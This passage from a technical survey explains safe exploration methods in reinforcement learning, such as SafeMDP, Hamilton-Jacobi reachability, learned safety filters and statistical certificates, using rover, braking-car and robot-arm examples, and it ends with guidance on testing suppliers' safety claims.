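| Cell measured | Its range | Lowest possible heights beyond it | Cells that meet the safety condition | Cell added |
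|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3.0 to 3.4 m | C 2.0, D 1.0, E 0.0 | A, B, C, D | C |
| C | 3.0 to 3.4 m | D 2.0, E 1.0, F 0.0 | A, B, C, D, E | D |
| D | 2.5 to 2.9 m | E 1.5, F 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | none |

After the first measurement, D meets the safety condition, but it is two moves away from {A, B}, so SafeMDP cannot add it until the next round. After the third, E is both safe and reachable, but the only way back from it is through F, which might be as low as 0.5 m, so SafeMDP leaves E out. E belongs to the largest safe set because a rover could stay there forever without getting wet, but the rover could leave only by driving into a cell that floods.

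SafeMDP measures only at "expanders", which are cells in the safe set where a high enough measurement would show that some new cell is safe. It picks the expander with the widest range and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path. After the rover has measured B, the only expander is C. The height of C could be as much as 4.4 m, and a measurement that high would show that E, two cells away, is safe. After the rover has measured D, no expander remains, because even if D measured 2.9 m, F could still have a height of 0.9 m. The rover stops with the safe set {A, B, C, D}.

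### What the theorem guarantees

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores all the states it can show to be safe. The theorem has six assumptions:

- The MDP is finite, and the agent knows its transitions, which are deterministic.
- The starting set contains at least one state, all its states are safe, and the agent can travel between any two of them without leaving it.
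- The safety measure r never changes faster than the smoothness bound L allows.
- The Gaussian process suits r. Formally, a measure of how much r varies, its norm under the model's kernel, is at most a known number B.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened so far, and never exceeds a known size.
- The agent sets β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ) at measurement t, where γ_t is the most information that t measurements can give about r.

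Safety holds whenever every range contains the true value, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, if a state s′ in the safe set justifies adding s, then r(s) ≥ r(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, so s is also safe.

Complete exploration is defined by the set the agent would reach if it knew r to within ε at every state in its safe set and kept adding states under the three conditions. The theorem guarantees that SafeMDP finds at least this set and nothing outside the set the agent would reach with ε = 0. On the tidal flat, both sets are {A, B, C, D} for small ε. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε², and it is larger when r can change quickly because γ_t is then larger.

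### Why repeated visits add no risk

The crossing robot can exceed any risk limit by crossing repeatedly, because it may slip each time. In SafeMDP, repeated visits add no risk, because transitions are deterministic and the only randomness is in the measurements. If all the ranges are correct, every state in the safe set is safe on every visit. The rover can fail only if a range is wrong, and the probability of that is at most δ for the whole exploration. With δ = 0.01, the total risk is at most 1%, however many times the rover visits a cell.

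The crossing example would be similar if Ledge either always held or always gave way, because one smooth crossing would prove that all later ones were safe. This reasoning also requires the safety measure to stay the same. If the tide washed sand away from C, the rover's old measurement there would no longer show that C was safe.

If the ranges are correct, SafeMDP's agent can travel between any two states in its safe set through safe states, so it can always return to where it began, however large the set grows. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent, in contrast, could build up small risks of not returning.

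### What a wrong smoothness bound does

The safety proof fails if L is too small. Suppose the designer of the tidal-flat rover assumes that neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.7 m, but the true drop from D to E is 1 m. Once the rover has measured D, it calculates that F is at least 2.5 − 2 × 0.7 = 1.1 m high. F and the way home from E now appear safe, so SafeMDP adds E. A rover that drives down to E can leave only through F, which is only 0.8 m high and floods.

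The rover may not notice the mistake at E. Its measurements there and at D allow heights of 1.9 m and 2.5 m, which differ by only 0.6 m, so they don't contradict the assumed bound. In general, the agent can discover that the bound is too small only by measuring on both sides of a steep drop, and it may have already gone down the drop by then.

The probability δ accounts only for unlucky measurements when the assumptions are true, so it doesn't cover this kind of failure. If a designer sets δ to one in a million but guesses L, the guarantee is no more reliable than the guess.

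A bound that is too large is safe but can stop exploration. With L = 2.5, the measurement at B guarantees a height of only 0.5 m at C, so the rover never leaves {A, B}. This is still complete exploration under the theorem's definition, which uses the same L to determine which states an algorithm could show to be safe. A proof of completeness therefore doesn't mean that the rover will see much of its surroundings.

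### The Mars terrain experiment

In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover in a 120 by 70 metre area divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25 degrees, or a rise of 0.47 m between squares. Driving down a slope may be safe when driving back up is not, so the method treated each move between two squares as a separate state with its own safety measure.

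The rover started on flat ground between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't get out of. Each method ran until it had taken 525 measurements or attempted an unsafe move.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe move |
| Safety and return conditions, but no preference for expanders | stayed safe, but explored only a small part of the area |
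| Safety condition only | soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety condition | crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison supports using both the safety condition and the return condition, since the methods that lacked either one failed. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment didn't follow the theorem's assumptions. The rover used β = 2, so each range extends 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Under the model, a move that only just passes the test has about an 8% chance of breaking the 25-degree threshold. The theorem's formula gives a much wider range, which with δ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1 already extends about 90 standard deviations each way at the first measurement.

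Turchetta and colleagues say they wanted to show that less cautious settings can work, and that β = 2 aims for safety at each measurement rather than over the whole run. Each newly approved move therefore adds its own chance of error, although repeating a move already approved adds none.

The experiment also judged safety from the Gaussian process's ranges directly and used L only to find expanders. The model's length scale, which sets the distance over which heights are strongly correlated, therefore replaces the smoothness bound in judging safety. If it is too long, the ranges are too narrow and the rover may judge unsafe states to be safe. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune such settings to get both safety and good exploration. A rover on unknown terrain could not tune them by trial and error without risking the accidents that the method should prevent.

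Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, since the standard calculation inverts a matrix with one row per measurement. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts a value as a weighted average of nearby measurements. The method keeps the reach and return operators and the smoothness bound, so a bound that is too small would cause the same errors.

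### When the agent doesn't know where actions lead

SafeMDP needs a complete map of the possible moves. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) replaces this map with the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If two states are a distance x apart, the same action takes the agent to states at most L_s · x apart. Another constant, L_a, limits how much a difference between actions can change the result.

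For example, suppose a push moved a cart from position 2 to position 3, and the same push moved it from 3 to 3.8. With L_s = 1, the same push from 2.5 must leave the cart within 0.5 of both 3 and 3.8, so it ends between 3.3 and 3.5. If the agent already knows that every position in that range is safe, then 2.5 is safe too. Each observed transition narrows the possible results of other actions, so the safe set grows.

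In this method, "safe" means that the agent knows a way to return to its starting set for certain. The designer doesn't have to supply a safety measure or a list of hazards. But as with Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, damage doesn't count as unsafe if the rover can still return.

The transitions are still deterministic and the agent observes them without noise, so the guarantee holds with certainty. However, Bıyık and colleagues assume that the designer has already estimated the constants L_s and L_a. They note that overestimates only make exploration less efficient. Underestimates would cause the same kind of failure as at F.

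The agent chooses the action with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per step needed to reach and try it. Bıyık and colleagues warn that choosing the action with the largest expected growth in the safe set can work badly when the dynamics are continuous. An agent may have to make several observations near the boundary before any new state can be added to the safe set.

### Earning rewards as well

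A rover that maps every safe square may spend most of its time on squares of no interest. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add an unknown reward to the problem. They keep the known deterministic transitions and assume that the reward is also smooth enough for a Gaussian process to predict.

SNO-MDP first expands the safe set as SafeMDP does, then stops expanding it and looks for the best rewards inside it. In this second stage, it assumes that each state's reward is at the top of its range, which encourages the agent to visit states it knows little about. Unlike optimism about safety, which could wreck the rover, this optimism is harmless because the agent stays in the safe set.

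The first stage can take a long time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for ending it early. The algorithm plans a path through any states that might be safe, assuming the highest plausible reward in states outside the current safe set and the lowest plausible reward in states inside it. If the best plan still stays inside the set, further exploration isn't worthwhile and the stage ends. Wachi and Sui prove that the agent then earns close to the best safe reward on all but a limited number of steps. A more practical version also considers how likely each uncertain state is to be safe. It lacks this reward guarantee, but neither version affects safety.

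The comparison used a 40 by 30 grid of real Mars terrain with an invented reward. The table gives each method's reward as a share of the reward earned by an agent that knew the terrain and rewards in advance.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping with a guarantee | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that seeks reward while expanding | 0.59 |
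| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of the methods took an unsafe action. SafeMDP ignores reward, so its low score is expected. The gap between 0.49 and 0.78 shows how much reward an agent can lose by continuing to expand a safe set that is already large enough for its task. As in the earlier Mars experiment, this one used fixed confidence settings instead of those in the theorem.

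### When actions have random results

With random transitions, one safe visit to a state no longer proves that the next will be safe. Roderick and colleagues therefore require the safe set to be controlled-invariant, as for a known MDP, so that repeated visits add no risk. This is difficult because the agent has to learn which outcomes are possible without trying dangerous actions.

The method works by analogy. The designer supplies a rule that matches the possible results of one action with those of another, and a limit Δ on how much their probabilities can differ in total. For the tightrope walker, a step on the low rope corresponds to the same step on the high one. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is zero.

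The designer must also supply a number τ such that every transition's probability is either zero or at least τ. Without τ, no amount of practice could rule out a very rare fall. Suppose the crossing robot can practise on a low copy of Ledge, where a slip does no harm, and τ is 0.01. If slips are possible, the chance of seeing none in n practice crossings is at most 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after 459 crossings. If the copy is only similar to the real Ledge, the robot has to add Δ to its estimate. For example, if practice shows that a slip on the copy has a probability of at most 0.005, and Δ is 0.0025, then a slip on the real Ledge has a probability of at most 0.0075. Since this bound is below τ, the probability of a slip on the real Ledge must be zero.

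In the actual crossing example, the robot would see slips in practice and would never cross the real Ledge. The method lets the agent find out safely whether there is any risk, but it doesn't let the agent take even a small risk that falls within a risk limit.

The method also assumes that every safe action just outside the current set has a return path whose actions all resemble ones already inside the set, with Δ at most τ/4. The agent must be able to travel between states in a reasonable time, because the actions it needs to practise may be far away. It must also know in advance which actions do immediate harm, though it need not know which ones lead to harm later.

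Roderick and colleagues' guarantees for their algorithm, ASE, depend on these assumptions. In their two simulated tasks, ASE and the other learners that stayed within a safe set never reached an unsafe state. Three standard learners without this protection averaged between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states, depending on the learner and the task. ASE also took far fewer poor actions than the other safe learners, because it expanded its safe set only towards the goal.

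A wrong τ is as dangerous as a wrong smoothness bound. If the designer sets τ at 0.001 on the windy site, where gusts are one-in-a-million events, the robot will probably see no gust in several thousand practice steps, conclude that gusts are impossible, and treat Base as safe.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) carries SafeMDP's three conditions over to random transitions more directly. A state's safety cost must be below a threshold, and the agent must have a guaranteed way back to the starting set that passes only through states below that threshold. The agent must also be able to reach the state only through states that meet both requirements. In each round, the algorithm uses its measurements to enlarge the set of states with an acceptable cost, then removes any that fail the return or arrival condition. Ledge would fail the return condition even if its own safety cost were low, because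 a robot returning to Base may slip and crash.

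## Continuous systems and learned safe sets

Cars, drones and robot arms have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so a designer can't list their states and delete the unsafe ones. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead uses a function that gives every state a number. The method is named after the partial differential equation that this function satisfies in continuous time.

### The worst margin on the best path

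The designer first chooses a safety margin l(s), which is negative in the failure set and at least zero everywhere else. For a car driving towards a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall, with negative distances for positions beyond it. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller keeps that smallest margin as large as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of { min over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t) }

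The safe set contains the states where V(s) ≥ 0. Unlike the values in ordinary reinforcement learning, V doesn't add anything up, so good moments can't make up for one bad one. In discrete time, with s′ as the state that follows action a, it satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

(Some papers measure violations instead of margins and swap "max" and "min", so a positive value then means danger.)

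Suppose the car can brake at up to 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. It is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can.

| Time | Speed | Distance left, starting from 12 m | Distance left, starting from 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 12 m | 9 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 4.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 0 m/s | 2 m | −1 m |

The recursion works backwards from the end. A car that has stopped 2 m from the wall has a value of 2. One second earlier the value is min{4.5, 2} = 2, and at the start it is min{12, 2} = 2, so 12 m is enough to stop. Starting from 9 m, the value is −1, so the car hits the wall.

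A car with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The state's value at distance d is therefore d − v²/(2b), and the boundary of the safe set is d = v²/(2b). With b = 5 m/s², the boundary is at 10 m for a speed of 10 m/s and at 40 m for 20 m/s.

A filter has to apply this test to the next state. When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the value is 2, but if it coasts for one second, it will be 2 m from the wall and the value will be −8. A filter that checks only the current state needs a threshold above zero, at least as large as the most the value can drop in one step.

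### Disturbances without probabilities

The calculation models wind, slippery roads and other disturbances as an opponent. The designer specifies a range for the disturbance, and the value is the smallest margin when the controller acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as a game in which the disturbance may react to what the controller has done so far but can't use information about the future.

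If the car's maximum deceleration can be anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², the opponent picks 3, and the safe distance at 10 m/s rises from 10 m to 16.7 m. The frequency of slippery patches makes no difference, just as with a risk limit of zero. A value of 2 means the car has at least 2 m to spare under every disturbance in the range. If the real deceleration falls to 2 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds.

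Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that planning for the worst case can be far too cautious and that assuming random disturbances is often more reasonable. The version of reachability they describe for random systems gives, under the best policy, the minimal failure probability m(s) instead of a margin.

### What a grid costs

The classical way to compute V is to divide the state space into cells and repeat the recursion until the values converge. With 100 intervals per dimension, the braking car needs 10,000 cells, one for each combination of distance and speed. At four bytes per value, a system with three dimensions needs a million cells and 4 megabytes of memory, while one with six needs a trillion cells and 4 terabytes.

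Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six dimensions. Two drones racing each other have twelve if each has three coordinates for position and three for velocity. With 100 cells along each dimension, their grid would need 10²⁴ cells.

### Learning the value instead

A neural network can store an approximate value function without a grid, and reinforcement learning can train it from sampled transitions. But the recursion above, like the one for m(s), has extra solutions, such as a constant below every possible margin, which would label every state unsafe. Fisac and colleagues therefore introduced a discounted version in 2019:

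V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

With γ below 1, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution and standard learning algorithms can converge to it. However, that solution is for a different problem, because the formula mixes in the current margin. The current margin is never smaller than the worst margin ahead, so the discounted value is never below the true one. The table shows three states from which the braking car ends up 1 m past the wall.

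| State | True value | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m away at 5 m/s | −1 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| 9 m away at 10 m/s | −1 | −0.88 | 0.23 |
| 39 m away at 20 m/s | −1 | −0.25 | 6.02 |

With γ = 0.9, the last two states look safe. The error is worst for the fast car because its failure is furthest in the future. A controller that decides more often needs a γ even closer to 1 because each second then contains more steps.

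The usual remedy is to count a state as safe only if its value exceeds a positive threshold. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) object that no simple rule links the threshold to γ. They tested the discounted method with γ = 0.9999 on a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The method was fully safe only with high thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to explore.

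Their alternative drops the discount and labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. They prove that every exact solution of the resulting equation, except the one that labels everything unsafe, describes a set in which the agent can stay safe forever. To avoid the all-unsafe solution, they include some examples already known to be safe in the network's training data. The method had fewer failures during training and was almost perfectly safe afterwards. However, the theorem covers only deterministic systems and solutions that are exact everywhere, and the algorithm checks its network only on the transitions it has collected.

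### Two methods that learn the policy as well

Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, learns the value function together with the task policy. In states where the agent can avoid all violations, according to the learned value function, the policy must maximise reward while continuing to avoid them. In other states, it minimises the worst future violation. Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on systems with up to 112 dimensions, most of them lidar readings.

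A year later, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) pointed out several weaknesses of RCRL in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RCRL applies only to deterministic systems and policies. Outside the safe set, it may not return to safety even when it could. It also learns little from partial improvements, because a policy that breaks a limit once by 3 units scores the same as one that breaks it by 3 units and then a hundred times by 2.

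RESPO learns the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. It uses this probability to weight two aims, earning reward without violations and keeping the total discounted violation low. The paper that introduced RESPO tested it on simulated robot tasks with up to 76 dimensions, where it gave the best balance of reward and safety among the methods compared. It had no violations in one running task. In a task with buttons and moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

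RESPO comes with a proof that its policy almost surely converges to a local optimum. The proof assumes a finite MDP and four learning rates that shrink towards zero at different speeds. When Ganai, Gong and colleagues made one of these rates 10 or 100 times larger or smaller, the reward dropped. Training stops after a finite number of steps, and the theorem does not bound the network's error at that point. Ganai and colleagues list limiting violations during training as future work.

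### Small errors and wrong models

A learned value function is usually least helpful near the boundary of the safe set, where it matters most. A filter does not intervene until the agent gets close to the boundary, so an agent that gets more reward by driving fast will spend much of its time there. If the network overestimates the value by 0.1 m, the braking car starts to brake 0.1 m too late and hits the wall at 1 m/s, regardless of its speed before braking. A state that the network wrongly labels safe may have no action that keeps the system in the set.

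An exact safe set for the wrong model can be worse. A filter computed for a deceleration of 5 m/s² lets a car travelling at 10 m/s get as close as 10 m to the wall before braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai update the safe set while the robot is running. Before deployment, they train a safety policy that takes both the state and physical parameters, such as a mass, as inputs. During operation, the robot keeps a range of plausible parameters. At each step it simulates the safety policy for parameters throughout the range and uses the lowest margin it finds as the value. If this value is above a threshold, the robot may take any action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The robot then uses each observed movement to narrow the range.

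They prove that this value never exceeds the true one over the simulated period if the range is a finite list that includes the true parameters. In practice, the parameters are continuous and the robot tests only some values, and they acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. The theorem also assumes that the safety policy takes over immediately, but the robot first takes one free action, so the threshold has to cover that step.

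In simulation, they compared this method with a fixed set based on a wrong estimate of the mass. The table gives the share of 200 trials that had no collision when the robot started close to danger and the mass could differ widely from the estimate.

| System | Fixed set | Updated set |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three links and damping | 64.5% | 87% |
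| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

The two methods did about equally well from random starting points. Updating helped most where the model error mattered, but it couldn't make up for a poor safety policy. The undamped three-link arm still crashed in about 60% of trials.

### What a statistical certificate covers

A designer can also test a learned set and state how much of it may be wrong. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats a learned safe set as "only a candidate safe set" and raises the threshold until the set passes such a test.

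Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give a test that tolerates some failures. The designer draws N states at random from the learned set, simulates the learned safety policy from each, and counts the failures, k. The designer then finds an ε that satisfies

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a share ε of the set were unsafe. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share is therefore at most ε. For example, if none of 688 samples fails, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 1% of the set is unsafe.

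Accepting a few failures can make the certified set much larger. In a nine-dimensional system of three cars that must avoid each other, Lin and Bansal increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 by lowering the guaranteed safe share of the set from 99.999% to 99.974%. The chance of an unrepresentative sample, β, was 10⁻¹⁶.

The certificate has a narrow meaning:

- It bounds the share of unsafe states under the distribution that the designer sampled from. It doesn't bound the probability of failure from any particular state.
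- It applies when the safety policy is in control from the start, whereas a filter lets the task policy choose where the safety policy takes over.
- It covers the simulated dynamics, up to the end of the simulated period.

The braking car shows why the first two points matter. Suppose the designer samples evenly from distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, and the learned boundary is 0.1 m too close to the wall. About 0.11% of the learned set is unsafe, so a certificate of 99.8% safety would be correct. But a car that keeps driving at the wall until the filter intervenes will hit it every time.

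*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction about its own certificates, which bound errors among sampled states, not among the states a running system visits. The paper certifies a learned policy for a drone that must overtake another drone and fly through a gate ahead of it. A rough certificate covers the whole region, and further sampling during the flight extends it near its boundary. Outside the certified region, a planner takes over and steers the drone back.

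Over 500 simulated starts, the drone succeeded more often with this method than with any of the other controllers tested. The certificates are loose, since they allow 10% of sampled cases to be wrong, with 99.9% confidence. Smith and colleagues use 158 samples, the number their formula requires to bound a single quantity. But the rough certificate needs separate bounds for about 30 time steps to hold at once, which requires about 740 samples by the same formula. The computation took 126 milliseconds per step on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between decisions, so the method isn't yet fast enough for a real drone.

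### Safe sets inside a world model

Some failures, such as spilling sweets from an open bag, are easy to see but hard to describe with coordinates. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute safe sets for such tasks from camera images. They first train a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states are failures, and its output serves as the safety margin. Reinforcement learning then solves the discounted recursion using runs simulated in the world model, so this stage requires no further real failures.

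In one test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle using images and its heading. The world model learned from 2,000 recorded runs with random actions, and its latent state had 544 numbers. Imagined runs were limited to 25 steps to keep them close to situations in the data. Across their experiments, Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for detecting unsafe states, where 1 is perfect, and 63.6% fewer safety failures than with an unfiltered policy learned by imitation. The F1 score combines missed dangers and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many errors were missed dangers. On a real robot arm, the filter corrected a human operator's movements to keep the sweets in the bag.

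If a world model makes random predictions, the recursion used by Nakamura and colleagues averages the value over the possible next states, which can hide a rare failure. In the crossing example, suppose the margin is −1 in Crash and 1 everywhere else. Base has a value of 1, Slide has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and Ledge has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Ledge looks almost as safe as Base, and even Slide passes a test that requires a value of at least zero. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled predictions instead, which would make the filter more cautious.

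Even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier, as they point out, because the robot tries to avoid failure in the world as its model represents it.

*AnySafe* (2025) makes these filters more flexible by letting a user supply an image at run time to specify what to avoid. A calibrated similarity threshold determines the size of the failure set. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies latent safety filtering to a Unitree G1 humanoid. It compares filters that use a camera, a laser scanner or both, and tests the camera filter on the real robot before and after fine-tuning.

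### When the world model is wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* how an error in the world model carries over to the safe set. They trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Nakamura and colleagues' filter reacted too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

Two more recent filters designed to detect such errors also failed. One compares the predictions of several networks and treats disagreement as a sign of danger. All the networks had learned from the same data, which did not include the slippery zone, so they made the same wrong predictions. The other checks whether the value function is consistent with its own later estimates, but a value function trained in the wrong model can be consistent with that model.

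Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. Recent errors set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value it finds in that ball. When predictions are good, the ball shrinks and the filter interferes less. In the slippery zone, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time.

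They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements under each filter. All the filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Nakamura and colleagues' filter and the consistency-based filter prevented few failures, while the other two still prevented many. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

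In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under changed conditions, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures, but it treated so many states as unfamiliar that it often stalled. The new filter completed the task more often than any other and had far fewer failures than the remaining two filters. On the real arm, it takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others, but it is still fast enough for 15 decisions a second.

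The method reacts to errors that have already happened, so it can't prevent a failure that is already unavoidable when the first error appears. Cao and Bansal say that it gives no formal safety guarantee, but they prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball. With the settings for the real arm, the bound is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with probability at least 75%. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery movements that the calibration data don't contain.

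## Testing a safe-set claim

Suppose a supplier offers the crossing robot with a filter and claims in writing that the filter keeps the robot safe. An evaluator can check the claim in five steps, with the test runs last because they take the most resources.

1. Identify the exact promise. It should name the failure set, the risk limit, the period the limit covers and the states in which a run may start. The claim fails if one of these is missing or doesn't fit the customer's use. A risk of 0.5% per crossing is little comfort to an owner who plans 1,000 crossings.
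2. Examine the model. A zero-risk promise needs a list of transitions that leaves out nothing the system can do, and any other promise also needs sound probabilities. A typical failure is a supplier who watched 50 smooth crossings and left the slip out, or who collected all the data on dry rock.
3. Look for errors in the computed set. For a zero-risk promise, every listed state needs an action whose possible results all lie in the set. For a positive limit, the supplier should provide upper bounds that pass the one-step check. One state that doesn't pass is a failure. So is a risk figure from value iteration that may have stopped too early, or a learned set whose certificate bounds only the share of unsafe states.
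4. Find out what the filter remembers. The evaluator can give it the same state and proposal after different histories. If a filter that should enforce a 1% limit over a whole run allows the hundredth crossing as readily as the first, it doesn't enforce the limit.
5. Weigh the evidence from runs. The policy, starting states and conditions should match the promise, and there should be enough runs. A common failure is a test with a gentler policy than the one the customer will use.

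The first four checks can refute a claim before the robot moves. But a model can pass every calculation and still describe the world inaccurately, so the evaluator also needs to run the robot.

### What clean runs can establish

If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, finds the 95% upper bound on p by setting this probability equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that p is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 runs with no failures.

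Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the textbook formula for a confidence interval breaks down when no failures have been observed. The interval's width is calculated from the observed failure rate, so the formula would put the risk at exactly zero.

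The evaluator needs about 470 runs in total to support the same 1% limit if one run fails, and about 630 if two fail. The evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level. If the supplier repairs the filter after a failure, the evaluator has to start the count again.

| True risk per run | Chance that 300 runs are all clean | Chance of a failure in 1,000 further runs |
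|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 5% | 99.996% |
| 2% | 0.2% | almost 100% |

The 0.5% row shows the crossing example with one crossing per run. The robot meets a limit of 1% risk per crossing, but it fails the test 78% of the time. When it passes, the evaluator correctly concludes that the risk per crossing is at most 1%, but the robot still has a 0.993 probability of crashing at least once over 1,000 crossings in deployment.

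Test runs should therefore be as long as the period the claim covers. Supporting a 1% limit on the probability of failure over 1,000 crossings takes about 300 runs of 1,000 crossings each, all without a failure. Even if every crossing carries the same risk, splitting the runs into shorter ones doesn't reduce the total of about 300,000 crossings. The runs must also be independent, because 300 crossings on one dry afternoon provide very little evidence about safety in rain.

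A single failure refutes a claim of zero risk, but no number of runs without failure can prove it. The evaluator can learn more from the same runs by recording near misses. The probability of at least one slip in 300 crossings is 0.95, and it is still 0.78 given that no crossing ends in a crash. One slip is enough to refute a model that leaves slips out, and half of slips don't destroy the robot.

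A safety claim about a filter usually covers every policy, but a run tests only one. An agent that never tries to leave the safe set will produce runs without violations under any filter, even a broken one, so the evaluator should also test an agent that does try to leave. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges the drawback that concentrating tests on the worst failures weakens the estimates for everything else and requires somebody to judge which failures are worst.

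### SafeZones and a policy's habits

Run records also show where a policy spends its time, but that region is not necessarily safe. *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a SafeZone as a small set of states that a given policy rarely leaves. The escape probability of a set is the chance that a run of fixed length visits at least one state outside it. The aim is to find the smallest set whose escape probability is at most a given limit ρ.

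Collecting the most visited states doesn't solve the problem. For example, a "lite" edition of an office program that kept the 90% most popular states might lack the one for saving a document, and then hardly anyone could finish their work. In a test on a 30 by 30 grid, a simple greedy method chose 60 disconnected squares that didn't contain a single complete run.

Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the smallest SafeZone is NP-hard, even when the transition probabilities are known and a run has only two steps. The proof uses a network in which every node has d neighbours and a walker moves to a random neighbour at each step. If k nodes are all linked to each other, a walker who starts among them stays there for two steps with probability ((k − 1)/d)². The probability is lower for any k nodes that are not all linked. A fast method for finding the smallest SafeZone would therefore also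 find fully linked groups, and finding those is known to be NP-hard.

The algorithm finds a set with slightly more than twice the smallest possible size and slightly more than twice the escape probability. For example, if 100 states are enough for an escape probability of 5%, then with probability at least 0.99 it finds a set of slightly more than 200 states with an escape probability slightly above 10%. The algorithm builds the set by sampling runs. If a run contains m states that are not yet in the set, it adds all of them with probability 1/m. This keeps rare runs that visit many new states from filling the set with states the policy hardly uses.

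However, the SafeZone definition contains no failure set. If the crossing robot's policy is to cross 1,000 times, it reaches Crash with probability 0.993, so any set with an escape probability of 1% has to include Crash. A robot that never leaves Base has the SafeZone {Base}, although the rock and the dangers around it are the same. The set describes what one policy usually does, so the evaluator has to compute a new set if the policy changes.

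SafeZones are still useful for monitoring. Cohen and colleagues suggest alerting the operator of an assembly robot whenever a run leaves the zone. An evaluator could use the same alarm to detect when a deployed robot enters states the tests didn't cover.

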